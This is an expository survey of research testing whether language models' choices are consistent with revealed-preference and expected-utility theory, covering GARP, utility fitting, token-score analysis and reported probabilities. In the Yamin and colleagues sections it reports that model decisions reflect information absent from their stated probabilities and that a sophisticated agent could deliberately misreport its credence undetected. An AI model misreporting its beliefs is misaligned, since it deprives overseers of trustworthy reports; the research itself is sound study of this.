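Roles can affect consistency more than the results for age and gender suggest. Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Assigning a profession may change a model's choices more than assigning an age, but differences between the experiments could also explain the contrast. Fixing a role ensures that the observer tests a single character, but that character may still be inconsistent.

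Researchers have also adapted GARP to questions without prices. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), models answer the same moral survey several times, with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers each time. The study calculates a version of the CCEI from the preferences between answers that these choices reveal.

### Fitting utilities to statements

Many questions about a model's values concern events that nobody can buy. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The 510 outcomes came from 30 categories, including politics, personal finances and the treatment of AI systems. They concluded that the models' preferences were largely transitive and stable when the questions were repeated, and that larger models were more coherent.

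There are 129,795 pairs of 510 outcomes, so utilities that predicted most of the answers would describe a real regularity. But they could still get many of the close comparisons wrong. Andrews adds that Mazeika and colleagues found large models broadly in line with expected utility, but that they did not test whether a single credence function and a single utility function together explain the choices.

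A 2026 study by Tak and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested whether models' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities. Andrews reports that they found widespread violations, although models that used more tokens for reasoning did substantially better.

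### Making an outcome better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged the conclusion of Mazeika and colleagues with a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it picks the improved version over A, A over B, and B over the improved version, its choices form a cycle.

The researchers selected outcomes from the 510 and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three better and three worse versions of each, for example a generator of higher or lower quality. Human reviewers checked the resulting ladders of seven versions, and another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each step from one version to the next was a real improvement. One hundred ladders remained. The researchers then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature zero.

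For each ladder and each unrelated statement, the seven versions give seven win rates. If the model is coherent, the win rate should never fall as the outcome improves. On average across 16 model configurations, this held in 59.5% of cases. When the models compared two versions on the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but their choices between versions and unrelated statements did not consistently reflect this ordering.

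Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning. These are the percentages of cases in which the win rate never fell:

| model | without reasoning | with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, made little difference to two of the others, and lowered GLM-4.5's score. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both columns, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with size. However, this comparison covers only one family of models, and companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

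The test is strict because a ladder has six steps, and a fall in the win rate at any one of them counts as a failure. If falls were independent and equally likely at each step, an 8% chance per step would produce the average score. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which better versions win more often, and it predicted held-out choices well. The language models clearly respond to the improvements, although a fall in the win rate still conflicts with their direct choices between versions.

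The test can also be too easy, because a model passes whenever the unrelated statement is much better or much worse than every version on the ladder. The win rate then stays at zero or one and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6's average win rates changed little from step to step, so its high score may partly reflect a lack of close comparisons. A fairer comparison between models would use statements that each model ranks somewhere in the middle of the ladder.

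Ajayi and colleagues also report large differences between topics. Without reasoning, the average score was 38% for personal freedom and 68% for life and species. They argue that noise alone would have spread the reversals evenly across topics, and suggest that models are less coherent about questions on which their training texts disagree. But these two topics had only three and four ladders, and religion, another low-scoring topic, had one, so the peculiarities of a few ladders could easily explain the differences.

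The researchers also describe the models' individual choices as decisive, because the win rates were close to zero or one. But at a temperature of zero, a model picks the more likely answer almost every time, even if the other is nearly as likely, so a win rate of 100% does not show a strong preference. To find out how close a choice was, we have to look at the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

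### Reading the scores behind a choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for seven *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Before such a model produces a token, it assigns a score u to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then gives each token's probability. Here the menu is the whole vocabulary, and the score divided by the temperature replaces sensitivity times utility. Buchanan and Foster offered the models two portfolios labelled A and B, described only by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The model had to answer immediately with a single letter. The score for "A" minus the score for "B" equals the log odds of choosing A at a temperature of 1, so one run gives the exact odds. For five *proprietary* models, which companies run on their own servers, the researchers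 mostly had to estimate the odds by asking the same question 20 or more times.

They measured six kinds of consistency:

1. *Completeness* is the probability that the model answers with one of the available labels.
2. *Reflexivity* measures how evenly it divides its choices when both labels describe the same portfolio.
3. *Monotonicity* requires it to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
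4. *Transitivity* requires that if it favours a over b and b over c, it also favours a over c.
5. *Continuity* requires its preference to change somewhere between a portfolio that it ranks below a reference portfolio and one that it ranks above.
6. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third option appears that is worse than both.

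A perfect score on each measure is 1. Completeness was at least 0.96 except for the two Llama models, and the larger of these gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the two labels. All twelve models scored 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The continuity score means little, because a model whose preference jumped abruptly from one portfolio to the other would also pass. The other three measures varied more:

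| model | reflexivity | transitivity | independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
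| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Transitivity was high for most models, although a model whose third answer was random would score about 0.5. The independence scores are easier to interpret as changes in odds. A score of 0.5 means that the inferior option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 3. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a factor of less than 1.2. Even a change by a factor of 15 need not reverse a model's choice, because odds of 100 to 1 would still favour the same portfolio by about 7 to 1.

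### When the order of the options decides

A reflexivity score near zero means that a model nearly always picks the same label when the portfolios are identical. This is harmless when the model gets the same portfolio either way, but the bias also affects choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster offered each pair to the open-weight models in both orders and counted how often the model picked the same position both times, which meant choosing a different portfolio each time. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It happened 14% of the time when one had a higher return but also higher risk, and 42% of the time when the model's estimated utilities for the two were equal.

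This may explain part of the disagreement between the earlier studies. A model can rank very different outcomes reliably and still be inconsistent about similar ones. It will then look coherent on a test with mostly easy comparisons but show many reversals on a series of small improvements. This inconsistency is also a problem for partial identification, because the questions that best narrow down an agent's utilities are between options she values almost equally, and the order in which the options are presented influences those answers most.

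Asking each question in both orders and averaging the log odds cancels a constant position bias, as it did for the mug and the scarf. Even if the observer sees only the choices, she can infer that the model's preference between the portfolios is weak compared with its bias when it picks the same position both times.

We can express the bias in terms of returns by dividing it by the effect of one percentage point of expected return on the log odds. On the menus that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk aversion, being listed first raised the odds that Qwen 3 14B would choose an option about as much as 2.2 extra percentage points of return would, with the risk term in their utility formula held fixed. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 4.5, even though this model had the best reflexivity score, because its odds barely respond to the order of the options and respond even less to returns.

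The position bias varies across menus. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option on the menus chosen for estimation and the second on menus drawn at random. Measuring the bias on one set of questions and subtracting it from the answers to another could therefore make the estimates worse, so an observer needs to ask each question with the options in both orders.

### Are token scores utilities?

Buchanan and Foster propose interpreting the scores as utilities. If we add a random number from a suitable distribution, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total, we get exactly the softmax probabilities. Economists use a model of the same form to describe an agent who maximizes utility plus random noise. They have to estimate a person's utilities from her choices, but we can read an open-weight model's scores directly.

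The mathematics is correct, but it applies to every token a model produces. A model completing a recipe gives scores to "salt" and "sugar", and the same formula turns them into probabilities, but we would not conclude that the model prefers one to the other. The scores show how likely each continuation is. Calling them utilities requires a further claim about what explains the scores.

Buchanan and Foster supply that claim by assuming that

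u(A) − u(B) = κ[V(A) − V(B)],

where V is the utility of a portfolio and κ, which plays the same role as the sensitivity in the softmax choice model, is the same for every menu. They use the formula V = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. A higher β means more risk aversion. After correcting for the order of the options, they found a positive β for all twelve models, ranging from about 0.003 for the Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral.

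Such differences can change a choice. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. A model with a β below 5/875, or about 0.0057, should choose B. The estimates imply that Qwen 3 14B would choose B, while GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, would choose A.

The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score differences. But the researchers had chosen menus to make the estimates as precise as possible, which favours large differences in return and risk. On menus drawn at random, the formula explained only 48% to 71%. The estimates of β changed little, so the formula captures a real tendency, but something else accounts for a substantial part of the scores.

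The consistency tests also count against the assumption. If the scores measured only the value of the portfolios, identical portfolios would get equal scores, and adding an inferior third option would not change the difference between the scores of the other two. It would be safer to say that the scores reflect the value of the options, their position, the rest of the menu and the wording of the question.

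The wording of a prompt can have a very large effect on a model's estimated attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with the same portfolios and two other prompts, a neutral rewording and one that presented the figures more compactly. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with the rewording and 0.00015 with the compact prompt. From these estimates, we would expect the model to pick the safer of the two portfolios above under the original prompt and the riskier one under the compact prompt. Gemma 4's estimates varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050. So we could reasonably ascribe a single attitude to risk to Gemma 4 across these prompts, but not to Llama 3.1 8B.

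Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, their method gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus not used in training. Training also made the model much less sensitive to the order of the options. The estimates show that the method can recover a utility function from a model whose scores follow the formula. They don't show that other models' scores follow it, because Buchanan and Foster trained this model's scores to match the formula.

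Their main results cover only choices the models had to make immediately. In a smaller experiment, they asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The effect of option order on the log odds grew for all four and reversed direction for Qwen 3 8B. It also grew relative to the effect of returns. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the favoured position rose from the equivalent of 4.5 percentage points of return to about 14. The estimated risk aversion fell for two models and rose for the other two.

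This seems to conflict with the benefits of reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. But the four models here are small, and the researchers prompted them to reason, whereas GPT-5.4 has a built-in reasoning setting. The two studies also measured different kinds of consistency. Until someone varies these features separately, an observer should treat the same model with and without reasoning as two agents and test each.

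### The missing test of SEU

None of these tests shows whether one credence function and one utility function can together explain a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster gave the models the expected return and risk of each portfolio, so the models did not have to judge how likely anything was. Testing GARP isn't enough either, because an agent can satisfy GARP and still violate SARSEU, as the investor who bought (5, 1) and (3, 4) did.

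Checking choices against SARSEU would test this directly, but as of August 2026 Andrews had found no study that applied it or a related test to data from language models. To run such a test, researchers would describe several states without giving their probabilities and have the model divide a budget between claims that each pay in one state. They would repeat this at many different prices, keeping the model's role fixed and varying the wording and the order of the states.

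A model that failed would not be unusual, since almost none of the human subjects in the experiments on SEU passed exactly. The graded version of SARSEU would show how far the model's purchases would have to change for it to pass. There is already some reason to expect failures, because Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found that models show ambiguity aversion when probabilities are unknown. If a model shares the preference for the known bag in Ellsberg's example, its identified set for SEU is empty.

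## Can a language model's credence and utility be told apart from its choices?

Even if no credence–utility pair fits a language model's choices exactly, an observer can use the softmax choice model to allow for noise and find the pairs that make the choices most likely. Helzner (2026) takes this approach in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. He mainly wants to measure how reliably an agent chooses the option with the highest subjective expected utility, but his simulations also show how much an observer can learn about credence and utility from noisy choices.

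### From descriptions to credences

Language models often choose between options that come with a description but no probabilities. Helzner represents each description as a list of numbers called *features*. Each possible outcome's score is a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax formula turns the scores into credences. For example, if the possible outcomes are getting nothing, a mug or a teapot, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the agent's credences in them are 9%, 24% and 67%. The observer has to estimate the weights from the agent's choices.

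She does know how the agent ranks the outcomes. The worst has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, but she doesn't know the utilities in between. Credences and utilities together give each option an SEU, and a second softmax turns the SEUs into choice frequencies. As before, the log odds of choosing one option over another are the agent's sensitivity, here written α, times the difference in SEU. The credences and utilities therefore affect the choices only through one number for each option. Different agents can easily arrive at the same numbers:

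| | credences for r (nothing, mug, teapot) | credences for s (nothing, mug, teapot) | utility of a mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| first agent | 20%, 50%, 30% | 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.4 |
| second agent | 30%, 50%, 20% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.6 |

Both agents give r an SEU of 0.5 and s an SEU of 0.4. If they are equally sensitive, they will choose r equally often, even though the second agent is more pessimistic about getting a teapot and likes mugs more.

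A third option might distinguish the two agents, because each agent applies the same weights to every option. Weights that make the second agent suitably pessimistic about r and s may make her too pessimistic about the third option, or not pessimistic enough, and her choices involving that option will then differ from the first agent's. It is harder for one set of weights to compensate for a wrong utility across all the options when there are more options and fewer features.

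### What the simulations recovered

Helzner tested his method on simulated agents, whose sensitivity, weights and utilities he knew. The Bayesian method starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of these quantities, and updates it on the choices. It then gives a 90% interval for each quantity, which contains the true value with 90% probability according to the updated distribution. The simulated problems had three outcomes and 15 options with five features each.

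The method recovered sensitivity well. For 45 of 50 simulated agents, the 90% interval for α contained the true value. The estimates were about right on average, although they were too low for the most sensitive agents. The method recovered weights and utilities less well. Their intervals were wide and narrowed slowly with more data, and errors in the weights tended to occur with errors in the utilities, as we would expect if credence and utility can compensate for each other.

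A standard check of the method did not reveal this weakness. Helzner simulated 999 data sets and confirmed that the intervals for each quantity contained the true value about as often as they should. But intervals can pass this check and still be useless. If a utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, someone who always answers "between 0.05 and 0.95" will be right 90% of the time without looking at any choices.

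He then added choices between lotteries with stated probabilities. These choices don't depend on the weights, so they should help separate utility from credence. Earlier, the frequencies of choices between sure prizes were enough to find the mug's utility. Helzner proves that sufficiently varied lotteries identify α and all the utilities.

In practice, the lotteries hardly helped. For each of 100 simulated agents, he compared 50 choices without stated probabilities with a mixture of 25 such choices and 25 choices between lotteries. The mixture narrowed the interval for the middle outcome's utility by only 0.8%, made the estimates of that utility no more accurate, and did not detectably improve the estimates of α. Doubling the choices without stated probabilities from 25 to 50, however, reduced the typical error in α by 27%.

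The prior for α, which has a median of 1, explains why the lotteries revealed so little. Suppose α is 1 and we offer the agent a choice between a mug for certain and an even chance of a teapot or nothing. She picks the mug 38% of the time if it is worth nothing to her, and 62% of the time if it is worth as much as a teapot. With 25 answers, the observed frequency has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so even a question aimed directly at the mug's utility would only just distinguish the two extremes.

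If α were 20, the same question would be very informative. An agent who gives the mug a utility of 0.4 would pick it 12% of the time, and one who gives it 0.6 would pick it 88% of the time. The 0.8% figure therefore applies to fairly insensitive agents who face 25 lotteries not designed to reveal utilities. Helzner says better lotteries and larger samples could improve the result, but warns that better lotteries help less when α is small.

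### Structure, design and priors

Some of these difficulties follow from the structure of the choice model and would remain under any prior. As in any softmax model, the choices determine only the product of α and the differences in SEU. Helzner proves that α is identified once the SEUs are known, but an observer of a language model doesn't know them. He says that the accurate estimates of α in his simulations depended on his priors and the design of the problems, and that the proof alone does not guarantee them.

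Identifying the weights also depends on the number of features and options. With three outcomes and five features, there are ten free weights, since adding the same amount to every outcome's score changes nothing. The 15 options provide 14 independent differences in SEU. Helzner checked 20 sets of weights drawn from the prior and found that any small change to them would alter some of these differences. So if we knew the utilities and α, enough choices would locally identify the weights. The weight estimates in the simulations were poor because 25 or 50 noisy choices contain little information.

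Helzner applied the method to real language models using 32 features and only 30 options. That left 64 weights to find for one task and 96 for the other, but only 29 independent differences in SEU, so no amount of data from this design can identify the weights.

This affects the utilities as well as the weights. With more features than options, we can choose credences for each option separately and find weights that produce them all. Whatever utility we assign to a middle outcome, we can then choose credences that give every option the same SEU as before. The choices alone therefore don't constrain the utilities between 0 and 1.

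The choices don't put an upper limit on α either. Suppose the log odds between the most and least attractive options are 10. SEUs lie between 0 and 1, so α must be more than 10. But an α of 20 fits if the two SEUs differ by 0.5, and an α of 100 fits if they differ by 0.1. Only the priors can favour one of these explanations. The prior for the weights matters as much as the prior for α, because it determines how far apart the SEUs are likely to be.

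### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models that are now several generations old. In one task, the models chose between insurance claims, and the outcome was how many of two investigators would agree that the chosen claim deserved investigation. In the other, they chose between bets on urns, some with unknown contents, and the bets paid between $0 and $3. Each task had 30 options, shown in menus of two to four.

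For every option, the model first wrote an assessment, and then it chose between the assessments. A separate program converted each assessment into numbers, which Helzner condensed into 32 features. He collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, presenting every problem in three different orders. He expected a higher temperature to reduce α, since it makes a model's output more random. These are his estimates of the change in α for each one-point rise in temperature, with 90% intervals:

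| | insurance claims | urn bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

On the urn bets, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at a temperature of 1.5. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance task could reliably detect only changes of about 36 or more for Claude, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

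Three alternative priors for α gave the same overall result. But these checks did not change the prior for the weights, so they do not rule out another explanation. GPT-4o wrote new assessments at every temperature. If its assessments made the options look more alike at high temperatures, the differences in SEU would have shrunk, which would look the same as a fall in α. Helzner points out that α describes the whole procedure, including the assessments and their conversion into numbers, and is not a general measure of how rational a model is.

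The urn bets show that the fitted credences may reflect little of what a model believes. Suppose a model dislikes unknown odds. Helzner notes that his method can explain its choices with a high α and pessimistic credences about the urns with unknown contents. If those credences don't fit the choices perfectly, the method can lower α to account for the rest. The estimates do not distinguish a dislike of unknown odds from pessimistic beliefs or from noise.

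### Could the reported probability be the credence?

An observer who knows an agent's credences can narrow down its utilities much further, and one way to learn a language model's credences is to ask it for probabilities. Researchers who ask people for probabilities often pay them more for accurate answers. That works if people want more money, but we can't assume we know a language model's utilities. One advantage of language models is that we can ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other.

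*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a way to test whether the probability a model reports could be the credence behind its decisions. The test doesn't require a particular utility function or form of noise, but it does require the assumption that an action's utility depends only on the action and the true state. Without this assumption, a utility function could reward whatever the model does in each case, and any behaviour would fit any report.

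Their first condition is that once we know the reported probability, we should learn nothing more about the true state from the model's action. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are in fact ill. It diagnoses 20 patients, of whom 12 are ill, and clears the other 80, of whom 18 are ill. The reports are accurate on average. But 60% of the patients it diagnoses are ill, compared with 22.5% of those it clears, so its decisions must reflect information that is missing from its reports.

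This condition is not enough by itself, because an agent that acts at random and reports random numbers would satisfy it. The second condition is that as the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. If the model can also defer the decision, the observer doesn't know in advance where deferral ranks among the actions by this measure, so a linear program searches for relative values of the three actions that make the shift consistent.

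Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions capture everything that can be tested in this way. If both hold, the model behaves just as some approximately rational agent would if its credences were the reported probabilities.

The experiment used four model settings: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease or diabetes, whether children had a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. Each of the 16 combinations of model setting and task had 200 cases.

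All 16 combinations failed the first condition. To measure how much information the reports left out, the researchers trained a program to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability, and then gave it the model's action as well. On average, adding the action reduced the prediction error by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three settings. The reduction also varied by task, averaging 16% for heart disease, but in several other combinations the action did not improve the predictions at all. The second condition held more often. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the condition in only one, Llama's judgments about fever. The other six were consistent with a weak version of the condition.

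A model that passed both tests might still misreport its credence systematically. Suppose a model always reports half its credence. It then has the same credence for any two patients with the same reported probability, so the report loses no information about its credence, and a higher report still means a higher credence. When there are only two states, as in these tasks, any report that always rises with the credence passes both tests if the credence itself would. Yamin and colleagues likewise describe passing as a failure to refute the report, and say that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport without being caught.

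### Inferring the costs of errors

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) uses reported probabilities to estimate how the same models weigh different errors on the same four tasks. If a model thinks a patient is ill with probability p, diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, and clearing the patient has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed illness. A model that minimizes expected loss and starts diagnosing at p = 0.2 must therefore consider a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm.

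The researchers extended this to three actions by adding a cost of deferral. They treated the reported probability as the model's credence and found the costs that best explained its decisions under the softmax formula. As with utilities, the formula does not determine the overall scale of the costs, so they compared only their ratios.

They also asked the models to state the costs themselves, both in general and for particular patients. For each set of costs, they then calculated the best action in every case and counted how often the model had taken it. In two further versions of the task, they added a probability to the prompt before the model decided. This was either the model's own earlier report or a reference probability calculated from the data, and they fitted new costs each time. These are the percentages of decisions that matched:

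| | fitted costs | stated costs, in general | stated costs, for each patient | fitted costs, own probability supplied | fitted costs, reference probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 94.5 | 98.8 |

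When no probability was supplied, the fitted costs matched between 61% and 82% of decisions, and the stated costs matched between 24% and 60%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. But the researchers could adjust only two ratios, so this advantage is unlikely to account for most of the gap. However, for Llama the gap almost disappears when it states costs for each patient.

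Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models describe their own objectives poorly. However, their prompts asked what the relative costs *should* be. A model might answer sensibly and still decide differently, just as a doctor might think missed illnesses should count for more than they do in her own practice. The result shows that the stated costs don't reliably predict what a model will do, but it is weaker evidence that the model cannot describe how it decides.

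Very different utilities can have a high match rate with the same decisions. The researchers found that some models deferred in nearly every case. If we assume that deferral carries almost no penalty, we can match nearly all these decisions, however bad we take a missed illness to be relative to a false alarm. Similarly, the agent who was so confident of rain that she always picked the rain act revealed very little about how much she wanted a mug.

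### When supplying a probability changes the costs

The last two columns of the table are a problem for the method's main assumption, that the number a model reports is the credence guiding its decisions. If it were, repeating that number in the prompt should change nothing. Instead, the models became more decisive, their decisions fitted the new costs much better, and the estimated cost of deferral rose relative to that of a false alarm. Perhaps the reported number did not guide the original decisions, and repeating it changed the credence the models acted on. Or perhaps it did guide them, and stating the probability explicitly changed the models' utility by raising their cost of deferral. The choices fit both explanations.

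Yamin and colleagues tested this further by predicting how much the reference probabilities would improve each model's decisions, measuring improvement with several fixed sets of costs. If the new probabilities changed only the model's credences, its original fitted costs should have predicted the improvement. Instead, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. When the researchers used costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the new costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they were predicting. But the negative correlation shows that supplying a probability did not simply replace the model's credence and leave its costs unchanged.

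Telling the models which costs to use gave a more encouraging result. With reported probabilities held fixed this time, the predicted improvements correlated with the actual ones at 0.56, and at 0.91 after refitting the costs. Separating credence from cost therefore has some predictive value. But the models did not always adopt the costs they were given. For GPT-5, the fitted cost ratios moved away from the requested ones in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

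The researchers checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could have distorted their estimates. Adding random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average altered the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Replacing each probability with the average of five reports altered it by less than 2%. Asking for the probabilities in a prompt that stated the costs of errors made little difference for most models but changed the estimates for Llama considerably.

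These checks are reassuring about random errors, which tend to cancel out over many cases, but a systematic distortion would not cancel. For example, a model might have to either diagnose or clear each patient, consider a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm, and always report half its credence. It would start diagnosing when its credence reached 0.2, but it would then report 0.1. An observer who took the report at face value would conclude that the model considers a missed illness nine times as bad. Adding noise to the reports or averaging them would not reveal the mistake, and neither would the two tests from February.

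Those tests also provide direct evidence against the assumption. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the decisions reflected information about the patients that the reports left out. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the gaps were mostly small, and the fitted costs may still be a useful summary of how these models decide. Reading them as the models' utilities would be risky, because the accuracy of the estimates depends on how closely a model's reports match what guides its choices.

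### Training models to act on their stated probabilities

If the prompt states the penalty for each kind of error, the observer can check the reported probability against each decision. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) does this with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. In one example, a model decides whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who drops out, so the model should offer support if it thinks the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

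The researchers took 200 cases from 20 data sets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. They combined each case with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision, for instance as a bet or a choice about insurance. The models had to give a probability and an action in the same answer. Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just given. Writing out their reasoning reduced this to 5% to 8% for three of the larger models.

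Such a contradiction doesn't show which part of the explanation is wrong. If a model gives the student a 20% chance of dropping out but withholds support, it may be acting on a lower credence, it may put less weight on preventing the dropout than the prompt specifies, or it may have misapplied the costs.

The reported probabilities were not stable either. The researchers asked the models for a probability based on the evidence alone, then asked again when they presented the decision. After allowing for random variation, the answers given without reasoning moved by about 16 to 24 percentage points on the same evidence. The SEU model requires credences to stay the same when only the payoffs change. The language models tested are much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may shift less, but an observer should not assume that a probability reported in one prompt still applies in another.

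Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep to their original probabilities and choose the action that followed from them. They did not show the models whether the events had occurred. One version taught the models to give short answers, and another taught them to write out the calculation. With short answers, the shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 percentage points, and contradictions became less common for every model. This improvement carried over well to subjects outside the training.

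The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the decision. When training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, models trained on short answers still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases. Training on written calculations worked better overall, and three of the larger models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases on familiar descriptions. But on excluded classes of descriptions, three models did worse than they had before training when asked to reason. They seem to have learned partly how to handle particular kinds of payoff, and not only the general rule.

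In another task, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half the cases. The right response was to identify what was missing and decline to act. Untrained models that answered without reasoning identified the situation correctly in only 11% to 43% of cases, while models trained on short answers did so in 85% to 99.7%. The best results came from combining two trained models, one that checked whether all the costs were present and another that made the decision if they were. For five of the six base models, this combination gave the right response in 88% to 99% of cases.

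Here, "right" means coherent with the model's own probabilities. Before training, a model's report often didn't reveal the credence behind its decisions. Training made the decisions follow the report more closely, which makes the report more useful to an observer but doesn't show what had guided the decisions before. It also doesn't reveal what the models value, because the prompts supplied the costs. A model could also be coherent with probabilities that are far from the truth, for example if it gave every student a 1% chance of dropping out and never offered support.
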